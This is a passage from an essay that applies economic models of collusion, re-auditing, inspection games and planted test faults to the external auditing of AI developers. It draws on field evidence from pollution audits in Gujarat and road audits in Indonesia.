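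In Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort's *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, the share depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervisor's information is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk, so it can vary within an industry. An overseer that estimated *k* at 0.3 from small audits could not assume that figure would hold when a flagship product was at risk.

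### Collusion-proof contracts and when to tolerate collusion

Under the collusion-proofness principle, a principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that leave the supervisor and the agent no profitable secret deal. If a contract invites collusion, the principal can foresee what the two will do and what each will end up with, and write those results into the contract so that they no longer need the deal. Tirole's buyer does something similar by openly paying the supervisor the 30 that the producer would otherwise offer in secret.

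Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, proved a version of the principle for people who share a public good, such as a bridge, and who each privately know what it is worth to them. They also found that the best collusion-proof arrangement is less efficient than what the principal could achieve if nobody colluded.

The principle also assumes that the principal knows which auditors would take a bribe. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) instead models a principal that can't tell auditors who would take a bribe from those who never would. A reward large enough to stop the dishonest auditors from taking bribes therefore also goes to honest ones who don't need it.

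Suppose that 100 auditors each find a serious problem and that ten of them would take a bribe to hide it. Paying every auditor 30 to report costs 3,000 and produces ten reports that the public would not otherwise have received, at 300 each. If a hidden problem does less than 300 of damage, the public is better off tolerating the ten bad reports. Kofman and Lawarree add that tolerance has another drawback, because the people under audit behave worse when they know that some auditors take bribes. Whether to tolerate bribery depends on the damage as well as the share of dishonest auditors. Tolerance can make sense for minor faults in a hiring tool, but it is much harder to defend for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

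Acting on a mistaken estimate of *k* can be worse than either policy. If the overseer sets the reward at 30 and the true *k* is 0.5, the developer can still outbid it. The public then pays rewards to auditors who would have been honest anyway, while the rest still collude.

### Capture of a public agency

A government agency that regulates an industry is also a supervisor. It informs a legislature that knows less about the industry, and companies may profit from that ignorance. Laffont and Tirole applied the three-party model to this situation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991).

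Their legislature responds to the threat of capture by reducing interest groups' stake in regulation, which lowers *G* instead of raising *R*. If hiding a finding is worth 40 to the developer instead of 100, the reward needed to keep an auditor honest falls from 30 to 12.

One way to lower the stakes is to give regulated companies weaker financial incentives. A company with a fixed-price contract keeps every dollar it saves, so one with secretly low costs makes a large profit and has a strong reason to hide them. If the government reimburses its costs instead, hiding them is worth less, but the company also has less reason to save money. Laffont and Tirole similarly found that pressure from consumer groups may lead to a uniform price for all of a company's products, which leaves the agency less room to favour one group of customers over another.

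AI law could make a similar trade. If an audit decides only whether a developer may release a model, the entire value of the release depends on one judgement. If a bad finding instead leads to a short delay or a release with fewer features, the developer gains less from a softened report, but it is also less deterred from building an unsafe model.

In the working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making*, Laffont and Tirole reject the view that the group with the highest willingness to pay captures the regulator. In their model, a group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation that leaves the legislature poorly informed. This is because the agency can hide evidence but not forge it. It can do the industry a favour by keeping quiet, but it has no similar favour to offer a group that wants the facts published, since publishing them is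 already its job. A developer with something to hide therefore has an advantage over a safety group with the same budget.

### Findings that can be forged or disputed

Much of what AI auditors report is "soft", meaning that other people cannot verify it and an auditor could invent or exaggerate it. An example is an expert's opinion that a safeguard would not stop a determined attacker. Rewarding soft findings creates a new problem, because if every adverse report earns 30, an auditor who found nothing can claim to have found something. The auditor can also demand money from the developer in exchange for not fabricating a finding.

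Baliga showed that the buyer can in theory solve this by asking the producer as well. Both parties report at the same time, and the buyer pays according to whether the reports match. With the numbers used earlier, the payments for a delivered unit are these:

| Reports | Producer receives | Supervisor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a low cost | 200 | 30 |
| Both report no information | 300 | 0 |
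| The reports differ | 0 | 0 |

A supervisor who invents a finding gets nothing, because the producer will not confirm it. If the finding is real, the two could agree to deny it and gain the producer an extra 100, but the supervisor would receive at most 30 of that in value, no more than the supervisor already earns by reporting truthfully. The producer has no reason to deny the finding alone either, since a mismatch leaves him unpaid. The buyer might bribe one of them to cause a mismatch and so avoid paying, so Baliga makes the buyer forfeit a large sum whenever the reports differ. The total cost is then the same as with hard evidence.

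The scheme relies on both parties having seen exactly the same thing, so that a mismatch proves one of them is lying. But AI auditors and developers can read the same evidence and sincerely disagree about what it shows, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's risk report. A rule that withheld the auditor's fee and blocked the product after every such dispute would punish honest disagreement and push both sides to agree in advance on what to report.

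Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, found another obstacle to collusion that the principal can use. Their supervisor has only a rough idea of the agent's true cost, so it does not know how much the agent would pay for a false report. An auditor who suspects a problem with a model is in a similar position, because the developer may know whether the problem is trivial or serious enough to ruin the product. If the auditor demands a high price for silence, a developer with little to hide will refuse, but a low price gives up most of what a worried developer would have paid. Some deals therefore fail, and supervision keeps its value as long as this uncertainty remains.

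Soft supervision, where outsiders cannot check the findings, is most valuable when the supervisor knows the agent's cost imperfectly. A supervisor who knows nothing is useless, but so is one who knows the cost exactly, because the supervisor and the agent can then bargain without friction and act as one. This is not a reason to give auditors less access. The result assumes that the two sides can make secret deals that always hold, and it does not apply to hard evidence. With hard evidence, a supervisor who finds proof more often always saves the buyer more, provided that *k* is below 1. Along with better access, auditors need a way to make their findings checkable, such as complete logs and tests that others can repeat.

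Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also found that the principal does equally well whether it deals directly with both the supervisor and the agent or only with the supervisor, who then makes terms with the agent. An overseer would then gain nothing by also dealing directly with the developer. But they acknowledge that the result may not extend beyond their simple case of two cost levels and two signals, and they cite a 2001 model by Celik in which the principal does strictly better by dealing with both directly.

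### Tacit leniency in repeated dealings

In all these models the parties make an explicit bargain and keep to it. Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, asked what happens if auditors and managers cannot make such deals. He noted that if explicit bribes were the main danger, shareholders should pay auditors according to what they report, as in Tirole's model. In practice, auditors usually receive a flat fee and face the threat of a lawsuit.

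Acemoglu's auditor hides soft findings to keep the job. Suppose an engagement earns the auditor a profit of 10 a year and would normally run for another five years, so it is worth 50 before discounting. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 60 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor an expected 30. That is as strong a temptation as the bribe in the earlier example, even though the developer has offered nothing.

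This kind of collusion requires a lasting relationship in which the auditor earns more than it could elsewhere and the manager can credibly threaten to dismiss it. The dismissal must also have a possible innocent explanation, or shareholders would take it as proof of bad news. In Acemoglu's model, auditors have other duties at which they might fail, so outsiders cannot tell why one was dismissed. Giving auditors more tasks therefore makes collusion easier. An AI developer that does not renew an auditor's engagement can cite confidentiality, staff time or a change of priorities, and outsiders will rarely be able to dispute the reason.

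Competition between auditors can make collusion less likely or more likely. In Acemoglu's model, auditors who face little competition are more likely to collude because they have more profit to protect. With more competition, an auditor loses less profit when a client leaves, but the client can also find a more lenient auditor more easily. The comparison between AI audits and bond ratings illustrates this second effect, since competition let bond sellers shop for favourable ratings. Which effect is stronger depends on how the replacement auditor would behave.

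Bonuses also work less well here than they do against explicit bribes, because they make the auditor's position more valuable and so give the auditor another reason to keep it. Acemoglu concluded that a flat fee combined with legal punishment is more effective. The prospect of a future job can have a similar effect to the prospect of renewal. Chiou added career concerns to Baliga's model and found that they may worsen collusion so much that the principal prefers not to reveal the supervisor's full record to the next employer. This conflicts with the usual advice to publish auditors' track records, though that advice still holds where the next employer wants a strict auditor.

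An explicit bargain leaves evidence, such as a message, a payment or a participant who regrets it, while tacit leniency may leave only a mild report. Tacit leniency may also affect more findings than a bribe would. A developer pays only for silence on the findings that matter to it, but an auditor who has to guess which findings will offend the developer may soften other findings too.

An auditor's behavior also depends on how strict it expects the others to be. A developer gains little by replacing a strict auditor unless it can find a lenient one, so the threat of replacement gives an auditor reason to give way only when others are lenient. In Acemoglu's model, two identical markets can therefore settle into opposite habits, one strict and the other lenient. In a field with only a handful of qualified auditors, the conduct of one or two could decide which habit takes hold.

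## How a second check changes the auditor's incentives

In the basic model of collusion, an auditor that hides a finding risks nothing, because nobody checks its work. If an overseer re-checks some reports, the auditor may later pay a penalty for what it hid, and the developer may have paid to hide a finding that comes out anyway. The size of the penalties determines how often the overseer has to check, but the overseer also needs a reason to keep checking when it expects to find nothing.

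### How often the overseer has to look

Let *q* be the chance that a hidden finding later comes to light, *L* the penalty the auditor then pays and *F* the penalty the developer pays. As before, hiding the finding is worth *G* to the developer, and *k* is the share of a side payment's value that reaches the auditor. The developer now expects to lose *qF*, so it will give up at most *G* − *qF*. If the auditor gets no reward for honesty, collusion fails when

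*qL* ≥ *k*(*G* − *qF*), or equivalently *q* ≥ *kG* / (*L* + *kF*).

Suppose *G* is 100, *k* is 0.3 and *L* is 50. If only the auditor pays a penalty, the largest bribe the developer would offer is worth 30 to the auditor, and *q* has to be 60% for the expected penalty to match it. If the developer also pays a penalty of 200, a *q* of about 27% is enough, because the developer then expects to lose about 55 and will offer no more than 45. A bribe of 45 is worth less to the auditor than its expected penalty.

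A re-audit will not expose every hidden finding. If each one misses half of them, the overseer has to re-audit about 55% of reports to expose 27% of hidden findings. If accidents and whistleblowers independently expose one hidden finding in ten, the necessary re-audit rate falls to about 38%. If only the auditor pays a penalty, 60% of hidden findings must be exposed, but re-auditing every report would expose only half. The auditor's penalty would then have to rise to at least 60.

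Penalising the developer also protects the overseer against a mistaken estimate of *k*. If *k* is really 1, the auditor's penalty of 50 can never outweigh a bribe worth 100. With the developer's penalty of 200 added, a *q* of 40% is enough to deter the bribe. At 50%, the developer has no reason to hide the finding, however little it costs to reward the auditor.

A second check won't deter collusion if the penalties are small compared with the sales at risk. In the earlier example of a finding that would cost $100 million in sales, the developer's best offer is worth $27 million to the auditor even if the developer is certain to pay a $10 million fine later. A $1 million fine on the auditor would not prevent that deal.

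### Penalties for the fault and penalties for hiding it

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, studied a company whose shareholders can use two kinds of auditor to check on a manager. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money but never collude. The best contract may have shareholders send in the external auditors at random, which is the basic argument for occasional re-audits. In AI auditing, a developer's regular auditor corresponds to the internal auditor, and the overseer's staff correspond to the external auditors if they never collude.

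Kofman and Lawarree also found that punishing the manager more heavily can make collusion more expensive to prevent, because the manager will pay a larger bribe to escape the punishment. This is compatible with the benefit of a high *F*, because the two penalties punish different things. A fine for the fault itself, which the developer pays when the auditor reports it, makes silence more valuable. If that fine is 50, *G* rises from 100 to 150, and the necessary *q* rises from 27% to 41%. Fining the developer for concealment reduces the value of silence, because the developer pays that fine only when a hidden finding comes to light.

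A legislator can't simply abolish fines for faults, because the fines also discourage developers from building dangerous models. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose from a bad report. But a developer that conceals a fault should lose much more than one whose auditor reports it.

In the re-audit condition, doubling the number of re-audits has the same effect as doubling the chance that each one finds what the auditor hid. The two may not be interchangeable for the first-level audit. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, found that if an auditor can conceal evidence but not forge it, the frequency of audits makes no difference, while more accurate audits still help. This result covers only a single layer of auditors, so it does not remove the need for a minimum re-audit rate, but it is a reason to spend on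 better tests before ordering more of the same ones.

### Setting two auditors against each other

An overseer may have no incorruptible staff to send. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, therefore start with two auditors who would both take a bribe. The two examine the same company at the same time and report separately. If one reports a fault and the other hides it, the first collects a reward and the second pays a penalty. A developer with 100 to gain can offer each of them at most 50. If the reward and the penalty are both 60 and bribes reach the auditors in full, the auditors face these payoffs, with the first auditor's listed first:

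| | Second auditor reports | Second auditor hides |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor reports | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
| First auditor hides | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

Each auditor does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Both would be richer if they both took the bribe, but neither can rely on the other to take it. The penalty only has to be slightly larger than the bribe.

The scheme assumes that the auditors cannot talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarree add that collusion becomes more likely if the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Both points matter in AI auditing, where a few organisations share staff, clients and a professional forum, and can expect to meet again at the next developer.

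Always sending a second auditor doubles the cost of auditing. Sending one only some of the time and raising the penalty to compensate would save money, but Kofman and Lawarree show that this can fail however large the penalty is. Suppose a second auditor follows half of the clean reports, the reward for reporting a bribed first auditor is 60, and auditors aren't told whether they are first or second. An auditor who expects the others to take bribes has a one-in-three chance of being second and able to collect the 60, so refusing a bribe is worth 20 on average. The developer can afford to offer about 67, so every auditor accepts, nobody reports anyone, and the penalty is never imposed. If the penalty is high enough, honest behaviour by everyone is also an equilibrium, but the developer and both auditors prefer the corrupt one.

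The proposed solution is to sometimes tell the second auditor that it is second. An auditor who knows this also knows that the first one took a bribe, and can collect the reward with certainty. The developer does not know which auditors have this information, so it cannot tell when it would have to pay more. The first auditor now faces a risk of punishment. In the example, if the overseer informs half of the second auditors, a reward of 85 and a penalty of 220 are enough to prevent collusion.

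Publishing audit reports would undermine this arrangement, because a second auditor who has read the first report knows that it is second. The developer could then bribe the first auditor cheaply and offer the second one as much as the reward. Kofman and Lawarree find that an overseer can't prevent this unless the reward exceeds the developer's entire gain. To use their scheme for AI audits, an overseer would have to start the second audit before the first report came out.

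### Why an overseer that expects honesty stops checking

The re-audit condition assumes the overseer can simply choose *q*. But if the overseer decides each year how much to check, and expects auditors to be honest, every re-audit looks like a waste of money. Auditors who foresee that the overseer will stop checking have no reason to stay honest.

Economists call the interaction between an overseer and an auditor an inspection game. Agarwal and colleagues solved a version for two AI programs, and the same formulas apply here. Suppose an auditor gains 30 by hiding a finding and loses 50 if the overseer checks. Each check lowers the overseer's payoff by 2, and the credit for catching an auditor raises it by 20. If the overseer always checked, auditors would hide nothing and it would have no reason to continue, but if it then stopped checking altogether, they would hide everything and it would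 start again. In the only equilibrium, the overseer checks 60% of the time (30/50), which leaves auditors indifferent between hiding and reporting. Auditors hide 10% of their findings (2/20), which leaves the overseer indifferent between checking and not checking.

If the penalty rises from 50 to 300, the overseer checks only 10% of the time, which saves it money, but auditors still hide 10% of their findings. Hiding falls only if the overseer's own costs and rewards change, for example if checks become cheaper. If each check of an innocent auditor costs the overseer another 5 in complaints and lost goodwill, the share of findings that auditors hide rises to 28%.

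Agarwal and colleagues point out that behaviour does not generally settle at this equilibrium. The overseer and the auditors may keep reacting to each other. After a scandal, the overseer checks more often and auditors become careful. When the checks then find nothing, the overseer cuts back and auditors relax again.

The overseer can break this cycle by committing to a rate of checks in advance. If the penalty is 300 and a law binds the overseer to check slightly more than 10% of reports, the expected penalty for hiding a finding exceeds the gain, so no auditor hides anything. A larger penalty is now useful because it lets the overseer commit to fewer checks. The commitment is politically difficult to sustain, because a successful overseer would spend its budget on re-audits that find nothing year after year. It would need a fixed budget or a legal minimum rate of checks to withstand pressure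 to cut spending.

Paying the overseer 40 instead of 20 for each auditor it catches cuts hidden findings in the example from 10% to 5% of the total. But some hiding always remains, because an overseer whose income depends on catches would stop looking if there were none. Mishra (2000), in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*, found the same for officers who earn both rewards and bribes from the offences they detect.

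Bonuses can also tempt inspectors to threaten innocent auditors. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) finds that the rewards that keep supervisors from taking bribes also give them a reason to extort money. It concludes that it may be best to allow some bribery but never extortion, because extortion discourages good behaviour. An auditor that expects threats from the overseer however well it works has little reason to work well. In *Corruption*, a review of the economic literature, Mishra (2004) sees a basic conflict between preventing bribery and preventing extortion.

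A lack of commitment can also make the first level of auditing worthless. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) considers a principal that cannot promise in advance to order an audit. An auditor whose independence is easy to compromise may then be useless, and even very stiff sanctions for fraud will not make one worth hiring. Khalil and Lawarree use this result to explain the demand for independent external auditors. In their model, as in the re-audit condition, collusion is costly because someone may detect it later. They also offer a justification for reforms that punish chief executives for audit fraud, which would correspond to a higher *F*.

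An overseer that can commit to a re-audit rate may not be able to afford the necessary rate for every auditor. In the earlier example, if it needs to re-audit 55% of reports but can pay for only 28%, spreading the re-audits evenly would deter nobody. The overseer could instead announce each year which half of the auditors it will check and re-audit 56% of their reports, which would deter that half but leave the others free to collude. Police do something similar when they crack down on speeding for short periods. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that random crackdowns can be part of the best monitoring strategy and reports supporting evidence from Belgian traffic data. Leaving half of frontier AI audits unchecked for a year would be harder to accept than leaving a road unwatched, because a speeding driver usually does limited harm.

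### Informed judgement against committed inspection

The choice between commitment and flexibility also affects auditors who would never take a bribe but might not look hard enough. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, September 2026) models this choice to compare two ways of overseeing financial auditors in the United States. Before the PCAOB, auditors mainly reviewed each other's work. Peer reviewers know the profession well and can often sense that an audit is weak, but in the model they decide how thoroughly to check only after seeing the auditor's report. PCAOB inspectors have no such private information in the model, but they can commit to a level of checking before the auditor starts work. Real reviewers and inspectors have some of both advantages, but the model separates the two to show what each contributes.

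In the model, half of all companies are bad and every company claims to be good. The auditor chooses an effort *e*, which is also its chance of recognising a bad company. It never rejects a good company and always reports what it finds. After a clean report, the overseer discovers the truth with probability *a*. If the overseer finds that the auditor passed a bad company, the auditor pays the penalty *L*.

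Two ratios drive the results. The first, *l*, is the auditor's penalty relative to its cost of effort. The second, *i*, is the public's loss from an undetected failure relative to the cost of checking. Both lie between 0 and 1. The auditor's best choice of effort is

*e* = *la*/2.

The auditor therefore works harder when it expects more checks. An overseer that relies on judgement sets its level of checking, *a*, to *i* times the probability that the company is bad. If it knows only that the report was clean, that probability is (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*), because all good companies and a share 1 − *e* of bad ones get clean reports. The overseer therefore checks less when it expects more effort from the auditor.

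Now suppose that the overseer receives a reliable tip about the company's true state with probability *s*. It does not check a company that it knows to be good, and it checks a company that it knows to be bad as much as its costs justify. On average, it checks a bad company with a clean report at the rate

*a* = *si* + (1 − *s*)*i*(1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*).

An overseer that commits in advance receives no tips but takes into account that its promise will change the auditor's effort. Its best rate solves

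3*la*² − (8 + 4*il*)*a* + 2*i*(*l* + 2) = 0.

With *i* and *l* both at 0.9, the equations give the results below. The last column adds the cost of checking to the expected loss from undetected failures, on a scale where each undetected failure counts as a loss of 100. With no overseer, the auditor would make no effort and half of all audits would be failures.

| Overseer | Auditor's effort | Checks on bad companies with clean reports | Undetected failures, share of all audits | Total cost per audit |
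|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, no tips | 18% | 40% | 24% | 33 |
| Judgement, tips in 15% of cases | 21% | 47% | 21% | 30 |
| Commitment | 24% | 53% | 18% | 32 |
| Judgement, tips in every case | 41% | 90% | 3% | 16 |

Without tips, commitment is better than judgement because the promise to check makes the auditor work harder. Judgement is much better when the overseer gets a tip in every case, because the overseer then wastes no checks on good companies and auditors know it will probably catch their failures. Gao and colleagues prove that there is always a level of information above which judgement is better.

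That level depends on whether the overseer counts its own costs. In this example, judgement has the lower total cost once tips arrive in about 6% of cases, but it lets through fewer failures than commitment only when tips arrive in more than about 28%. Between those rates, an overseer that weighs its costs against failures would choose judgement, even though commitment would prevent more failures. That may be a sensible saving for ordinary company accounts. If an undetected failure could be catastrophic, the public might lose far more than the overseer assumed.

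Raising the penalty *l* from 0.5 to 0.9 has opposite effects on the two overseers. The overseer that relies on judgement without tips reduces its checks from 42% to 40%, because it trusts the auditor more. The committed overseer increases its checks from 50% to 53%, because each check motivates the auditor more. The auditor's effort rises in both cases. In the inspection game, a higher penalty has no effect on honesty, but that result seems too pessimistic when auditors and overseers can adjust their effort gradually instead of choosing all or nothing.

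The case for commitment is stronger when checks are expensive, because an overseer that can't commit is then reluctant to follow up even a suspicious case, and auditors know this. If checking costs three times as much in the example, judgement has the lower total cost only when tips arrive in at least about 9% of cases, and it prevents more failures only when they arrive in at least about 39%. Deep re-audits of AI developers would be expensive, which is an argument for fixing their number in advance. Tips from employees who report problems and developers that disclose incidents would strengthen the case for judgement. An overseer could also promise a minimum rate of checks and use tips to choose additional cases, but Gao and colleagues do not model that combination.

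Gao and colleagues' model probably makes peer review look better than it is, because it omits leniency between firms that review each other, which they leave to future research. They also assume that the committed overseer keeps its promise and that there is no bribery.

### Who checks the overseer

If auditors take bribes, overseers may take them too. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992) observed in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* that existing models had ignored this. An auditor negotiating a bribe has to consider the chance of being caught and then having to bribe the person who caught it.

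Mishra's model, which builds on this idea, shows that even a corrupt overseer deters some collusion. Suppose the developer gains 100 from hiding a finding, side payments lose no value in transfer, and two parties who negotiate a bribe split the gain equally. Without an overseer, the auditor needs a reward of 100 to report honestly. An honest overseer that catches 40% of bribes and imposes a penalty of 200 costs a dishonest auditor 80 on average, so a reward of 20 is enough. If the overseer instead always takes bribes, it will let the auditor off for a bribe of 100, half the penalty. The auditor then expects to lose 40, so the necessary reward is 60. The corrupt overseer therefore lowers the necessary reward by half as much as the honest one.

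Additional levels of corrupt overseers help much less. If a third level can catch the second with the same probability and impose the same penalty, the second will demand a bribe of 120 instead of 100 to cover the risk. The auditor's expected loss rises from 40 to 48, so the necessary reward falls from 60 to 52. The reward never falls below 50, however many such levels a government adds. An honest overseer helps more at a lower level. An honest third level above a corrupt second one reduces the reward only to 44, while an honest second level reduces it to 20.

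Mishra's alternative is to have two officers supervise the same person instead of placing one above the other. The first officer can't guarantee protection because the second may still discover the offence, so the offender will offer the first a smaller bribe. If a second auditor has a 40% chance of finding what the first one hid, the reward needed to keep the first one honest falls from 100 to about 67, even with no penalty for taking bribes. Mishra found that overlapping supervision tends to produce less corruption than a hierarchy, but it isn't always better for society once the officers' effort is taken into account.

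An overseer could also escape the regress by testing auditors on cases where it already knows the answer. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) analyses contracts that use such tests. The working-paper version (Rahman, 2010) begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. She cannot see whether he does it. If she pays him for reporting a discrepancy, he will invent one, and if she pays him a flat wage, he may not look. So she sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a discrepancy, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

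The payments depend on how often Ann plants a discrepancy. Suppose she plants one on one night in ten, counting takes Bob effort worth 1, and she pays him 10 for spotting a planted discrepancy and about 1.11 for correctly reporting that everything is in order. If he counts, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting his effort. He also earns 1 on average if he skips the count and always reports a discrepancy, or always reports none. Paying slightly more for each correct report makes counting the better choice. Bob's reward for spotting a planted discrepancy has to grow as Ann plants them less often, so an overseer that plants few faults must be able to make large payments.

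Rahman lists many real examples of such checks. The US Transportation Security Administration projected images of bombs onto the screens of airport baggage inspectors. Government investigators smuggled nuclear material across the US border to test the border patrol. Police departments in New York dropped wallets containing marked money near officers to see if the officers would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, mixed images of known quality into the work.

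This can stop the regress because Ann does not need another person to check Bob's answer. Rahman also considers monitors who find a shortcut that no test can distinguish from real monitoring. Such a shortcut must still detect the violations that monitoring would detect, or a test would expose it, so nobody needs to prevent it. Rahman proves that the chain of shortcuts ends under fairly general conditions, such as a finite number of possible actions.

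The contract fails if the person who knows about the planted fault tells the monitor. Rahman acknowledges this weakness, although in his model the monitor and worker gain nothing by withholding the secret or by sharing it honestly, unless both want to avoid effort. An AI developer has a stronger motive to share it. If an overseer asked the developer to hide a dangerous behaviour in a model as a test, the developer could warn a friendly auditor, who would pass the test and remain lenient about real faults. To prevent this, the overseer would need to build or alter the test model itself, or work with a few people at the developer whom it could hold responsible for a leak.

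Planted faults are better at detecting laziness than collusion. An auditor that reports every planted fault has shown it can find such faults, but it may still hide a real one if it can tell which faults are planted. Planted faults deter collusion only if the auditor believes that any fault the developer asks it to ignore could be one the overseer already knows about.

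## Field evidence on re-checked auditors and inspectors

The most direct field test of re-checking auditors took place among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their readings. Studies of extra layers of government oversight in Indonesia and China provide less direct evidence on auditors, but they show more clearly how misconduct can move elsewhere.

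### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began to require an annual environmental audit from factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

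The safeguards did not produce honest reports. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

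The auditors' reported readings clustered just under the legal limit. For suspended particulate matter, the fine particles and droplets in boiler smoke, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. Engineers from independent colleges then measured the same pollutant at the same places and found 19% of factories just under the limit and 59% above it. If the clustering had occurred because factories clean up only as far as the law requires, the engineers' readings would have clustered too. Across the eight pollutants the researchers compared, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

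The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor paid to hide pollution has no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier, so auditors probably made up some of the false readings to save the cost of measuring. The two motives worked together in this market, because the factory wanted a passing report and making one up was the cheapest way to supply it.

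### What the experiment changed

The researchers randomly selected about half of the 473 factories for a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of factory, so they did not compete for these clients.

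In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, judged by the re-measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The researchers wanted to reward correct readings whether the factory was clean or dirty, which a bonus for each violation would not do.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers re-measured readings under both systems. The results for particulate matter were:

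| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Assigned, centrally paid and re-checked | 39% | 14% |

For all pollutants together, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reports remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those firms reported more pollution at factories that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors.

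About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those in the comparison group. Part of that difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

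The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports gave factories a reason to clean up where the regulator was likely to act on those reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where a factory was no more than 50% over.

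### Why the effect of re-checking is uncertain

Every factory under the new system got random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together, because the sample was too small to test each part separately. We therefore don't know how much of the 80% came from re-measurement.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some re-checking. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, randomly assigned auditors would still not be paid enough to do the work. Without checks, auditors could keep a higher fee or hand part of it back to the factory. The argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

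The accuracy pay started later, which gives a little more information about its effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the money made auditors more accurate. But all auditors under the new system became eligible at the same time, so the estimate assumes that nothing else changed for them then.

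It is also unclear why the auditors' reports changed during the first year. On the researchers' fitted trend, auditors under the new system reported 0.22 standard deviations more pollution than the others at the start of that year, but the gap had closed by its end. Duflo and colleagues attribute the decline to factories reducing their pollution. But the reports would show the same pattern if auditors had grown careless after learning that errors carried no penalty.

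The second year cannot isolate the effect of re-checking either, because the researchers needed the re-measurements to calculate the auditors' pay. It shows what may happen when a re-check affects an auditor's income. That is closer to the re-audit condition than the first year was, when auditors had to guess whether inaccuracy would lose them future work. The 80% figure also comes from the end of the second year, when auditors were paid for accuracy, so an overseer cannot use it to predict the effect of re-checks without consequences.

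With the bonus, the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the worst-paid. A factory facing closure could easily have offered more, so the bonus alone can hardly have stopped determined bribery. Auditors may have feared being struck off, factories may have found it hard to make a deal with an auditor they had not chosen, or much of the earlier misreporting may have come from underpaid auditors doing poor work rather than from bribery.

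Re-checking alone may also make auditors more accurate. When the engineers began to re-measure readings under the old system as well, auditors who had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at other factories that still hired and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and they did not select these factories entirely at random.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

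Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested more frequent audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money. In some villages, he raised the chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency from about 4% to 100%, and told officials this before construction began. Nobody re-checked the auditors. The agency audited village teams whose spending already needed approval from a village meeting, so the experiment tested adding an official check to weaker local ones.

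To find out how much money was missing, Olken sent his own engineers to dig ten holes in each road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Other staff surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages. He also built four short test roads under close watch to learn how much material is normally lost during construction.

The audits reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2% of the total, a fall of 8.5 percentage points. Olken's alternative calculations mostly gave similar results, although one put the fall at 4.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, since villages the agency visited during construction did no better than those it visited only afterwards.

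Almost a fifth of the money was still missing even though every team knew an audit was coming. The auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, but mostly in procedure, such as an incomplete ledger or a missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement. They rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution. In terms of the re-audit condition, the overseer checked every project but had far less than a 100% chance of proving and punishing an offence. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and had more to lose from a bad result read out at a public meeting.

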